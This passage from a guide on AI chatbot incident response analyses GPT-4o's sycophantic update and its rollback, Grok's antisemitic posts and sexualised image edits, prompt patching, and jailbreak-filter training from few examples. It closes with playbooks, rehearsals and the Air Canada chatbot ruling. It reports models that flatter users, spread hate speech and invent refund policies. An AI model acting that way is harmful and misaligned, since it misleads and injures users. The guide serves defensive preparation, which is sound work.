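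OpenAI's switch also fails closed, so every job it controls stops if the switch breaks or someone tampers with it. If the retailer copied this for the whole assistant, a fault in the switch would cut off every customer. Failing closed makes more sense for the refund tool, where a fault would at worst make some people wait longer for their money.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI used a prompt edit and then a rollback to deal with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and it also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

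- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, which it completed on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, it was clear to the company that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The prompt edit reduced much of the harm while OpenAI prepared the rollback. This was a good use of a prompt edit because nobody had to rely on it for long.

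OpenAI took a full day to roll back the flattering model, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It can reverse ordinary code much faster. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change in July 2025 that was live for only 55 minutes, though that fault also produced error messages, which the flattery didn't. A one-hour rollback would have reduced the flattering model's time in use from five days to about four. If OpenAI had recognised the problem on Friday, even a 24-hour rollback would have reduced it to about two days.

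#### How good changes combined badly

The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users.

During this stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

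To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 6 points above a flattering one, and three changes favour the flattering reply by 2, 2.5 and 3 points. With any one change, the honest reply still scores at least 3 points higher, and with any two it scores at least half a point higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 1.5 points higher, and training starts to make the model more flattering. Real training is much messier, but even a team that tested every pair of changes could miss a problem like this.

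#### Why the good results won

OpenAI also tested the combined model. The results were generally good in automated tests, and also good in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

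The good results were weaker evidence than they appeared. The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings among its measures, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them, so it was likely to do well on that measure. The automated tests didn't measure flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it, so this failure was easier to foresee than the sofa refund.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the testers. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each launch, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. Giving testers more weight is probably right, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they have felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If that happens at every launch, the company can't block a launch whenever testers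 feel uneasy.

The developer could have asked the testers for examples instead. If the testers had picked ten conversations that felt wrong and compared the old and new models' replies side by side, they might have narrowed "slightly off" down to "it agrees with everything I say" in an afternoon.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes, in some cases without any prompting. xAI blamed a change it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The change was to "upstream" code, which presumably assembles the model's input, and it brought a set of abandoned instructions back into use.

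xAI says it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. The change was live for 16 hours, or until about 3 p.m. So even if the company noticed only at noon, Grok kept posting for another three hours. Overnight, the faulty code had already been running for some time before xAI saw a problem, which is a good reason not to make such changes at 11 p.m. unless someone is staying up to watch.

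Grok's shutdown came in stages. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok appeared to stop posting text on Tuesday afternoon but kept posting images for a while. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* (CNN) adds that people could still talk to Grok in a private tab. Stopping only the public replies can be justified because bystanders see them, but it is risky when nobody yet knows whether the private chat has the same fault.

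To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to check whether the problem goes away. These pointed to three of the old instructions. The first told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to prioritize engagement over its core values and to go along with hate speech already in a thread. These instructions, like "be warm and helpful" in the furniture shop's prompt, affected much more than the chatbot's style.

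xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. It turned the account back on that Saturday, when it posted its explanation.

#### Doubts about the explanation

Critics suspect that xAI blamed an accident for the effects of a deliberate policy. NPR reports that the weekend before the incident, a system prompt update told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed this line the following Tuesday but didn't include it among the three lines it later blamed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found a similar line in the revised prompt, which now asked for empirical evidence. It calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and attributes the problem to Elon Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok.

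The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came within a day of the code change. But ablations can mislead when a failure requires two causes together. If the old instructions produced those posts only in combination with the line added that weekend, removing the old instructions would stop the posts and make the added line look harmless. Unless xAI also tested the old instructions without that line, its experiments can't rule out this possibility. The Decoder notes that xAI publishes too little about how it trains and controls Grok for outsiders to check.

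It is unclear whether changing the instructions was enough. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, computer scientist Talia Ringer said that a real fix would probably require retraining the model, and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids". xAI blamed the instructions, not the model. Both could be partly right. Removing the old instructions may stop the antisemitic posts, but a model that starts praising Hitler when told to be blunt and engaging could do it again under a similar prompt. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the shutdown, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which change fixed what.

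xAI had given similar explanations before. In February 2025 it blamed an employee for a prompt change that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised reforms, as Newsday (2025) reported. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* adds that the employee had got around the company's code review.

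xAI made its system prompt public after the May incident, but the July instructions came in through code, so someone reading the published prompt might not have seen them. Each time, the company reversed the change that it blamed. It still hadn't found a way to stop the next bad change from reaching users.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. This time xAI left the public replies on, but on 9 January 2026 it limited image generation in them to paying subscribers. People could still make such images for free in the Grok app. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying subscribers.

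In July, xAI stopped Grok's public replies within a day, before it knew the cause. In January there was much less to investigate, because the tool was doing what users asked, but xAI took about two weeks to restrict it effectively. Charging for a feature reduces the number of people who misuse it and makes them easier to identify, but subscribers can still get the same images. xAI could have immediately disabled all editing of photographs of people and left the rest of Grok running, though this would have blocked some harmless edits. Speed also mattered more than in July, because nobody can recall an image once strangers have copied it.

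In both incidents, xAI restricted one way of using Grok and left another open. Whoever is on call for a chatbot needs a list of every place people can use it, including the app, the website and any other companies' products.

### How a quick patch causes new failures

The retailer's engineer wants to keep the exception for bereaved customers, so instead of rolling back she adds another line: "Never make exceptions because of a customer's personal circumstances, except after the death of a person." This fixes the hamster case, but it also leads the assistant to refuse a wheelchair user who asks the driver to collect a chair from upstairs, because the request seems to be for an exception based on personal circumstances.

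People usually write a patch in response to one bad conversation and with that conversation in mind, but the model applies it to all 200,000 conversations a day. Like any edit to a prompt, the patch may also change replies on subjects it doesn't mention.

Grok needed more patches within days of its return. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the internet, where it could find the viral "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025). Publicity about the first failure had caused another. When people asked Grok for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI instructed Grok to form its own view, and not to trust or search outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. xAI later had to add "even when asked" to the second instruction.

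These patches could easily prevent Grok from giving good answers to questions about its own behaviour. If someone asks why it praised Hitler in July, the best answers are on the web, but the patches instruct it not to search there for such questions.

Old patches are also a hazard if nobody removes them. xAI had already abandoned the instructions behind the July posts but left them in the code, where a later change could reactivate them. The retailer should record why it added each line and delete the line completely when that reason no longer applies.

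### Checking a patch

The retailer can check a patch in three steps before it relies on it.

To test the patch, staff cut off each of the 30 failing hamster conversations just before the bad reply and let the patched assistant answer, using a dummy refund tool. One good reply isn't enough. Suppose the old prompt granted a particular refund only 20% of the time. A patch that did nothing would then pass a single replay 80% of the time, but it would pass 14 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.8^14), so 14 clean replays are fairly good evidence that something has changed. Staff should also vary the wording, for example by having the customer mention a goldfish or a divorce instead of a hamster.

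After patching the assistant, staff run regression tests to check whether the patch has broken anything else. These tests are saved conversations that the assistant used to handle correctly. The most useful ones are close to the boundary between what the patch should and shouldn't change. For example, the daughter whose father died should still get her refund, and the wheelchair user should still get help with the chair. If the assistant passed 480 of 500 tests before the patch and 477 after it, staff can rerun the old version to see how much its score varies by chance. They should also check which tests changed, since ten new failures and ten new successes would leave the score unchanged. After each incident, they add the new failure to the set.

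**Watching the live rates.** The hamster refunds came about six times an hour. A judge that catches 80% of them would flag about five an hour, so by the rule of three, about 40 minutes without an alert would be good evidence that the patch works. For a failure that happens ten times a day, equally good evidence takes about nine hours. The small shop, with 200 conversations a day, would need most of a year to confirm a fix for a one-in-20,000 failure, so it has to rely on replays. Staff should also watch for side effects, such as more refusals, more requests for a human, or a sudden drop in refunds. If they release the patch to a few customers first, any mistake will affect fewer people.

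All this can take a day or more. If someone has already disabled the refund tool, the assistant can't give away money during that time. Good containment therefore also leads to better repairs, because the engineer can test the patch instead of rushing to release it to stop the losses.

### Training a filter from a few examples

Training a filter used to be a slow remedy because people had to collect and label thousands of examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed that one example of each kind of jailbreak, a message written to get around a model's safeguards, could be enough. For each of six kinds, they gave a language model a successful example and had it write up to 1,000 variations. They then trained a filter on those variations and on harmless messages.

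The filter cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. Most of the benefit came from the variations. About 12% of attacks still succeeded without them, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000. The filter refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. Simpler filters that looked for patterns in the text also stopped many of the original attacks but did much worse on altered ones.

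More recent work has tried to train filters on new threats without making them less accurate on what they already handle. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that updating a single shared filter can reduce its accuracy on older threats. It proposes training a separate filter for each new threat and a router that chooses which filter examines each message. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports more success updating a single filter, which adapted to a new attack in a median of two training steps and kept almost all its accuracy on familiar messages.

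The best evidence from real use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it updates the filter that it sells to other businesses:

1. Staff confirm a new kind of failure and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the new problem is help with gambling, the harmless half includes requests for help with giving it up, so that the filter doesn't simply learn to block the subject.
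3. Software checks the examples and keeps mainly those that the current filter finds difficult.
4. The system trains a new filter from the original base model, using the new examples and those it kept from earlier rounds. If the result is bad, Sangfor can throw it away and keep the current filter.
5. The new filter goes into use only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new problem and loses no more than 5 points on any older one. The score counts both missed threats and false alarms.

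A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new problems. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language that the models writing the examples were weak in, and staff took over. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, whose product the paper describes, but they also tested the filter on published attacks that it hadn't been trained on, where it scored between 92 and 97.

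The 5-point allowance limits only the drop from one filter to the next, so a filter that lost 4 points on an old problem in each of six rounds would pass every time and end up 24 points worse. This didn't happen at Sangfor, where scores over six rounds rose on five of six general safety tests and fell by 0.2 points on the other. A company that copies the method should still compare each new filter with the original as well.

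Fast training also doesn't help if nobody notices the failure. Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on six of Sangfor's new problems, and it never adapted to two of them. It adapts when it detects unusual messages, and the harmful messages in these two cases looked ordinary. Sangfor's system combines customer reports and staff research with software that searches for unfamiliar subjects. The company has a person confirm each problem, which makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the filter with false examples.

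The retailer is more likely to have a handful of customer complaints than 30 clear examples. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed for this situation. A model turns the complaints into general rules in plain language, and the filter consults those rules when it judges a new message, so it doesn't have to be retrained. However, a few complaints could produce a rule that is far too broad, such as refusing everyone who mentions a death.

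LiSA therefore doesn't use a general rule until it has enough evidence for it. It calculates a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. If the rule has been right s times and never wrong, and the estimate allows a 5% chance that the true figure is lower, the formula is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

This gives 22% after one success and 87% after 20, although the rule has a perfect record in both cases. When similar cases have had different outcomes, LiSA writes narrower rules, which could distinguish the death of a father from the death of a hamster. In simulations, LiSA beat similar methods and still worked well when one complaint in five was wrong. Kim and colleagues haven't shown that it copes with real customers, who might complain about a refusal only because they wanted the money.

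Peng and colleagues point out that learning from failures works best when each failure does little harm. The retailer can accept 30 undeserved refunds while it trains a filter, but not one child's allergic reaction to a latex mattress.

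## Preparing the response before launch: people, playbooks and rehearsals

The retailer could stop the hamster refunds within minutes because the refund tool already had an off switch, the log recorded prompt versions, and someone had kept Sunday's prompt. If the engineer had needed to build all this on Monday afternoon, the assistant would have kept issuing refunds while she worked.

Several organisations publish guides to this kind of preparation. Most of the people who write them work in computer security, so they tend to assume that an incident has an attacker. But an incident can happen without one. For example, the retailer's assistant could start telling customers they can return any mattress within 100 nights, even though the retailer has no such policy, none of its documents mention 100 nights, and nobody tricked the assistant.

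### What the published guides cover

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, the US standards institute NIST's general guide to security incidents. The guide defines an incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks a law or a security policy. The mattress promise might break consumer law, but the guide covers only cybersecurity, and all seven of its example incidents involve an attacker.

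It is still useful for the parts of preparation that don't depend on the cause. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down who may shut a system down, to divide duties with suppliers by contract, and to share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting until recovery is over. They leave out detailed procedures because these change too quickly for a fixed document.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, comes closer. One of its opening examples is Air Canada's false refund policy, which OWASP describes as an AI failure rather than a traditional cyberattack. OWASP counts any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes", so the mattress promise qualifies. But the guide's instructions for particular events cover only attacks on AI systems, their supply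 chains and model providers, so it has no procedure for a case like Air Canada's.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, offers the most guidance on LLM applications. It lists what to log and suggests containment steps for different designs, such as clearing a chatbot's memory, quarantining the documents it retrieves, or disabling an agent's tools. It counts harmful outputs and gradual decline as incidents, and one of its examples is an AI that closes a curtain when somebody says "thanks". However, all six of its sample playbooks are about attacks. Its category of "hallucination exploitation" is for cases where someone uses a model's false statements to do harm, so it doesn't cover the mattress promise, which does harm without anyone exploiting it.

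Staff can take the wrong steps if they assume an incident was caused by an attacker. The Coalition's quick containment measures include blocking users and their internet addresses. In the mattress case, these measures would block a customer who asked an ordinary question, while the chatbot would keep making the false promise to everyone else.

The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) covers malfunctions as well as attacks, and notes that NIST's guide was not written with AI in mind. It discusses how well staff can observe what an AI system is doing and how precisely they can control it. A retailer that can stop its assistant but can't tell which part is faulty will probably shut down more than it needs to. The book is mostly conceptual and leaves detailed procedures to later documents.

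The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) divides AI incidents into attacks, misuse and malfunctions, which gives deployers a simple way to check what any of these guides covers. A deployer can use the Coalition's advice on logs and NIST's on authority and contracts, but will probably have to write its own procedures for malfunctions.

### Six roles and three people

An incident like the mattress promise requires six kinds of work. A large retailer can assign each to a different person, but in a small shop one person has to do several.

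| Role | What the person does about the mattress promise | Who does it at the small shop |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Decides what to stop, assigns the work and keeps one shared record | The owner |
| Engineer | Makes the change, searches the log and looks for the cause | The web developer |
| Subject expert | Confirms what the returns policy really is | The shop manager |
| Lawyer | Advises on whether the promise binds the company | The owner, after phoning a solicitor |
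| Communications | Answers reporters and writes any public statement | The owner |
| Customer service | Warns colleagues and contacts affected customers | The shop manager |

*Expect the unexpected*, Jolanda Kumakaw's presentation on how Google handles such incidents, describes the lead as the single owner of the response, who keeps the shared document up to date and makes sure teams aren't working against each other. This is hard to combine with engineering, because someone absorbed in a log file will forget to phone people. A small company should therefore keep the lead and engineering roles separate, even if it combines all the others.

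Security teams are most likely to forget the subject expert and customer service. OWASP suggests nine specialists to add to an ordinary response team, including a prompt injection analyst and a red-team lead, but none of them talks to customers. An engineer also can't tell whether the mattress promise is false, because the marketing department may have launched a 100-night guarantee that morning without mentioning it.

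For companies with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP recommends a team of five to seven, some of them part-time or external. A furniture shop may not have seven employees, but three people can manage if all of them know how to switch the assistant off. Suppose each can respond within 15 minutes 70% of the time. If only the developer can switch it off, the shop can stop the assistant within 15 minutes 70% of the time. If all three can, the figure rises to 97% (1 − 0.3³), as long as one person being unavailable doesn't make the others more likely to be unavailable too.

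In a sample table of responsibilities from the Coalition for Secure AI, the lead consults legal staff about taking a model offline. Pausing a model shouldn't have to wait for a lawyer, though a public statement can. At the retailer, anyone on call can pause the assistant on their own, and the lead can tell the lawyer afterwards.

### What must exist before launch

Everything in this table is easy to claim and fairly easy to check.

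| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Off switch | Someone who isn't an engineer turns the assistant off on the website and in the app, while a colleague keeps a conversation open to see whether that stops too |
| Versioned prompts | The engineer restores last week's prompt and confirms that the assistant is using it |
| Logs | Someone picks one of yesterday's replies and finds the prompt, model version and documents behind it within ten minutes |
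| Fallback to staff or fixed answers | With the assistant off, someone tries to return a sofa using only the page that replaces it |
| Staged release | The engineer sends 1% of customers to the assistant, then sends them back to the old system |
| Provider contact | Someone calls the number on a Sunday |

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a minimum standard for the off switch: staff must be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't know the cause. OWASP's example target for the most serious incidents is 15 minutes. The shorter target is realistic for a chatbot if the switch already exists, and meeting it would spare thousands of the retailer's customers.

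The fallback is the requirement deployers are most likely to underestimate. If the retailer turns its assistant off for two hours, about 17,000 conversations have to go elsewhere, and the phone lines can't take them all. Fixed answers to the 20 most common questions would help most of these customers. The returns manager should approve the answers before launch, when there is time to get them right.

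#### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged release, a small share of customers gets the assistant before everyone else. Suppose it invents a policy in one conversation in 1,000. In three days with 1% of customers, it would have 6,000 conversations and invent about six policies. In a full launch, it would invent about 600 in the same time.

If staff check all 6,000 conversations and find no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in 2,000. The retailer can then move to 10% of customers for a week, which adds 140,000 conversations. If none of those fail either, the limit drops to about one in 47,000. These limits hold only if staff notice every failure. If an LLM judge does the checking and catches 80% of failures, the limits are a quarter higher. Rarer failures will still reach the full launch.

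The retailer should choose the customers at random and keep each one in the same group, so that nobody switches between the assistant and the old system. Volunteers and employees are easier to recruit, but they may be more patient than a customer whose wardrobe arrived broken. Staff should also decide in advance what would stop the release, because after a week of good sales figures it is tempting to explain away two policies that the assistant invented.

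A small trial didn't stop OpenAI from launching the flattering GPT-4o, so the retailer needs people to read the replies as well as count the thumbs up. The small shop could open its assistant to a quarter of its customers and have the manager read all of their conversations. There would be about 50 a day, which would take less than an hour to read at a minute each.

#### What to agree with the provider

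The Coalition for Secure AI makes model providers responsible for the robustness of the model and its built-in safeguards, and deployers responsible for prompts, application filters and detecting incidents. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may notice an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across them. It is much less likely to notice a chatbot inventing a refund policy, because it doesn't know each company's real policy.

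A large retailer can negotiate. It should ask the provider for:

- 60 days' notice before it changes or retires a model, with both versions available during that time
- prompt warning of any fault that could affect replies
- a named contact who answers at night
- access to the provider's own records of the retailer's requests, and a date when it deletes them
- a written rule on when the provider may cut off the service to contain an incident of its own

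Notice of changes matters with every supplier, not only the one that trains the model. If its contract had required written approval for changes, the eating disorders charity could have refused the generative AI that its supplier added.

The small shop has to accept standard terms, but it can choose a provider that offers dated model versions and publishes their retirement dates. It can also run a program that sends the assistant 20 questions about returns every morning. If an unannounced change causes errors in 5% of answers, and the program varies its questions, the chance of at least one error is 64% on the first morning and 95% within three mornings.

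### A playbook for an invented refund policy

Staff can prepare for failures that nobody can list in advance. An assistant can go wrong in countless ways, but staff have only a handful of useful first moves, so a playbook can cover how to respond to a harm before they know its cause. Nelson and colleagues accept that detailed procedures for every situation are impossible, and suggest covering the most common incidents and the most urgent tasks. The retailer could write one playbook for each main pattern of failure, plus a single page for unexpected failures, with instructions on whom to call and how to switch the assistant off.

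Here is the one for the mattress promise.

**This playbook applies if** the assistant has told a customer about a refund, deadline or charge that isn't in the returns policy, even if you don't know why it did.

**First 15 minutes (person on call)**

1. Open an incident record. Paste in the conversation, and note both when the assistant sent the reply and when someone noticed it.
2. Compare the reply with the current returns policy. If you can't tell within five minutes whether it is wrong, assume that it is.
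3. Switch refund questions to the fixed answer and turn off the refund tool. If either step fails, switch off the whole assistant.
4. Ask a refund question on the website and another in the app to make sure the change worked.
5. Phone the incident lead. Tell customer service to take callers' details without confirming or rejecting the promise.

**First day (incident lead)**

1. Ask the returns manager for the correct rule. If there isn't one, the manager decides on one today.
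2. Have the engineer search the log for everyone who received the false rule, in any wording.
3. Put customers who have already acted on it, such as by sending back a mattress, at the top of the list.
4. Decide with the lawyer whether to honour the promise and whom to notify. Customer service then contacts the customers on the list.
5. Have the engineer replay the conversation 20 times with the current system, then with the previous prompt, the previous model and different documents. Ask the provider whether it changed anything.
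6. Send everyone involved an update at noon and at five, even if there is no news.

**First week (incident lead and engineer)**

1. Correct the prompt, documents or code. Test the correction on the failed conversations and the regression tests.
2. Restore refund questions for 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. Stop again if the assistant invents another rule.
3. Keep the incident open until the LLM judge has checked every refund reply for three days and staff have read 300 of them, without finding an invented rule.
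4. Hold the post-mortem, add the failure to the tests, and rewrite any step of this playbook that didn't work.

The timetable resembles Microsoft's, which has stages of an hour, a day, and several days or weeks. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with written criteria for ending it. By the rule of three, even if 300 replies are clean, 10,000 refund conversations a day could still contain about 100 false promises, so the judge has to check the rest.

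Guides disagree about what to do first in an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI advises copying the evidence before containment, while Microsoft puts containment ahead of investigation. If the log automatically saves every reply and version, the person on call can contain the problem immediately without losing evidence. Otherwise, they can capture a screenshot first, which takes ten seconds.

The search in step two of the first day matters most when the invented rule is worse for customers than the real one. If the assistant tells people that they can't return sale items, many will give up without complaining, and the retailer will find them only if it looks.

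### Rehearsing it

To start the rehearsal, an engineer changes the prompt for a few dummy accounts so that the assistant promises 100 nights. Two colleagues pose as customers and ask about mattresses. The people on call know that a rehearsal will happen this month, but not when. The monitors run as usual, and the team has to notice the promise, find the playbook and follow it, changing only the dummy accounts.

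Halfway through the rehearsal, the organiser announces that a reporter has a screenshot and that the engineer on call is on a plane, so somebody else has to find the log. The retailer can test the chatbot's real off switch separately, for a minute or two at a quiet hour.

The organiser records when the chatbot gives its first false reply, when a person learns of it, when someone gives the order to contain it, when the chatbot gives its last false reply, and when the affected customers have heard from the retailer. These five times give four measures.

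| Measure | Runs from | Until | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The first false reply | A person knows | 50 minutes |
| Time to decide | A person knows | Someone orders containment | 20 minutes |
| Time to contain | The order | The last false reply | 4 minutes |
| Time to inform users | The last false reply | Affected customers have heard | 2.5 hours |

If the real assistant made six such promises an hour, it would make about seven in these 74 minutes, five of them before anybody noticed. Halving the time to detect the problem would prevent two or three promises, while halving the time to contain it would prevent hardly any.

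Real incidents should be measured the same way. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Plan Form* helps because it has separate boxes for when an incident occurred and when someone discovered it. A form with only one date would leave out most of the 72 days Anthropic took to find the Philadelphia tip.

The organiser should check whether the team responded correctly as well as how quickly. If the people posing as customers received the false promise in 20 different wordings and the log search finds only 16 of them, one in five real customers who received the promise might never get a correction. Some rehearsals should also be false alarms, so that staff don't learn to pull the switch every time. For example, the chatbot might offer a 100-night guarantee that looks like a mistake but that marketing did launch that morning.

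The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises with changing scenarios, as well as hands-on drills for log analysis and containment. Microsoft asks for at least one exercise a year with a new kind of harm or an unclear cause. Neither gives evidence for its interval. For the small shop, a half-hour exercise twice a year and after any change of staff is probably enough. People who expect a rehearsal tend to respond faster than they would on an ordinary night, so the measured times are probably too short.

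### How good the evidence is

Tuscano and Pagna Disso provide one of the few direct tests of such preparation. Their response framework for generative AI, published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* in January 2026, includes a structured playbook and six recurring types of incident. They evaluated it through simulated incidents and reviews by AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies. Resolution times were shorter than with baseline procedures, and the framework scored 86.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where an average product scores about 68.

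They also measured agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If p is the share of cases on which two raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Their kappa was 0.88. If two people chose among six equally common types, they would agree by chance one time in six, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed on 90% of cases. Such agreement matters because people who classify an incident differently will use different playbooks.

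These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations, and the researchers were testing their own framework. The study is also mainly about security incidents, though it includes the spread of misinformation. Resolving incidents faster in an exercise doesn't necessarily mean less harm to customers, particularly if most of the harm happens before anyone notices.

Real incidents provide even weaker evidence. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it still had the previous version, and Who Gives A Crap shut its agent down immediately. But companies that prepare well may also be more careful in other ways, and outsiders usually learn about a company's preparations only if it chooses to describe them. Nobody seems to have compared the harm from real chatbot incidents at deployers with and without a rehearsed plan.

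Most of the case for preparing therefore rests on reasoning. The reasoning is strong for simple controls: an off switch might take an engineer a day to build, and it can't be used in an incident unless it already exists. The reasoning is weaker for quarterly exercises and a team of nine specialists, which cost far more and may add little. Many companies lack even simple preparations for ordinary security incidents. The AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 Japanese survey in which few small and medium-sized companies had emergency procedures ready.

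### Whether planning encourages careless launches

A manager who is eager to launch might skip a week of testing on the grounds that the chatbot can be turned off if it invents a policy. The guides could unintentionally encourage this. The AI Safety Institute, for example, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable", although it wants better response as well as prevention.

A response plan could increase harm by making a team overconfident about launching. Suppose a plan cuts the time to stop a failure from six hours to two. If nothing else changes, the harm falls by two-thirds. But if the plan also makes the team confident enough to launch an assistant with four times as many failures, the harm ends up a third higher than it would have been without a plan. None of the guides measures how plans affect launch decisions, so nobody can say how often this happens.

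Writing the plan can also make a launch more careful. The retailer can't finish its playbook until the returns manager has approved the fixed answers, and the team may discover in a rehearsal that nobody has decided what to do about customers who have died. A company without a plan can still launch carelessly, and leaving out the off switch would then mainly hurt its customers.

The retailer can reduce the temptation by having someone outside the launch team approve the launch and by charging each incident's cost to the team's budget. If a basic test would have found the failure, the post-mortem should cover why the team launched without running it, even if staff responded quickly.

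The person who approves the launch could also sort the failures testers found by whether the retailer can undo them, as in the severity scale. An occasional false refund promise need not delay the launch if the retailer budgets for it. But before launch, the retailer has to fix a wrong answer about latex or keep the assistant off the subject, however good its playbook is.

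## Telling users, making good the harm and reporting to authorities

After the retailer corrects its returns assistant, some customers will still be worse off because of what it told them, and a few will ask for their money back. The best-known ruling on such a claim is a Canadian small-claims decision in a case that, like the sofa refund, began with a death in the family.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

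Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that anyone who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims made after the trip.

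Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada wouldn't pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

The tribunal treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) sets out what a customer has to prove, and Rivers, who decided the case, found for Moffatt on every point:

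1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
3. It made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
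5. The customer lost money as a result. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that this implied the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase that many retellings wrongly attribute to the airline. He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, and Rivers asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms as well, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

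Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88 by his own method, but he made two $10 mistakes in the airline's favour. He added tickets of $794.98 and $845.38 and got $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and he made the other mistake in working out one of the bereavement fares.

### How far the ruling reaches

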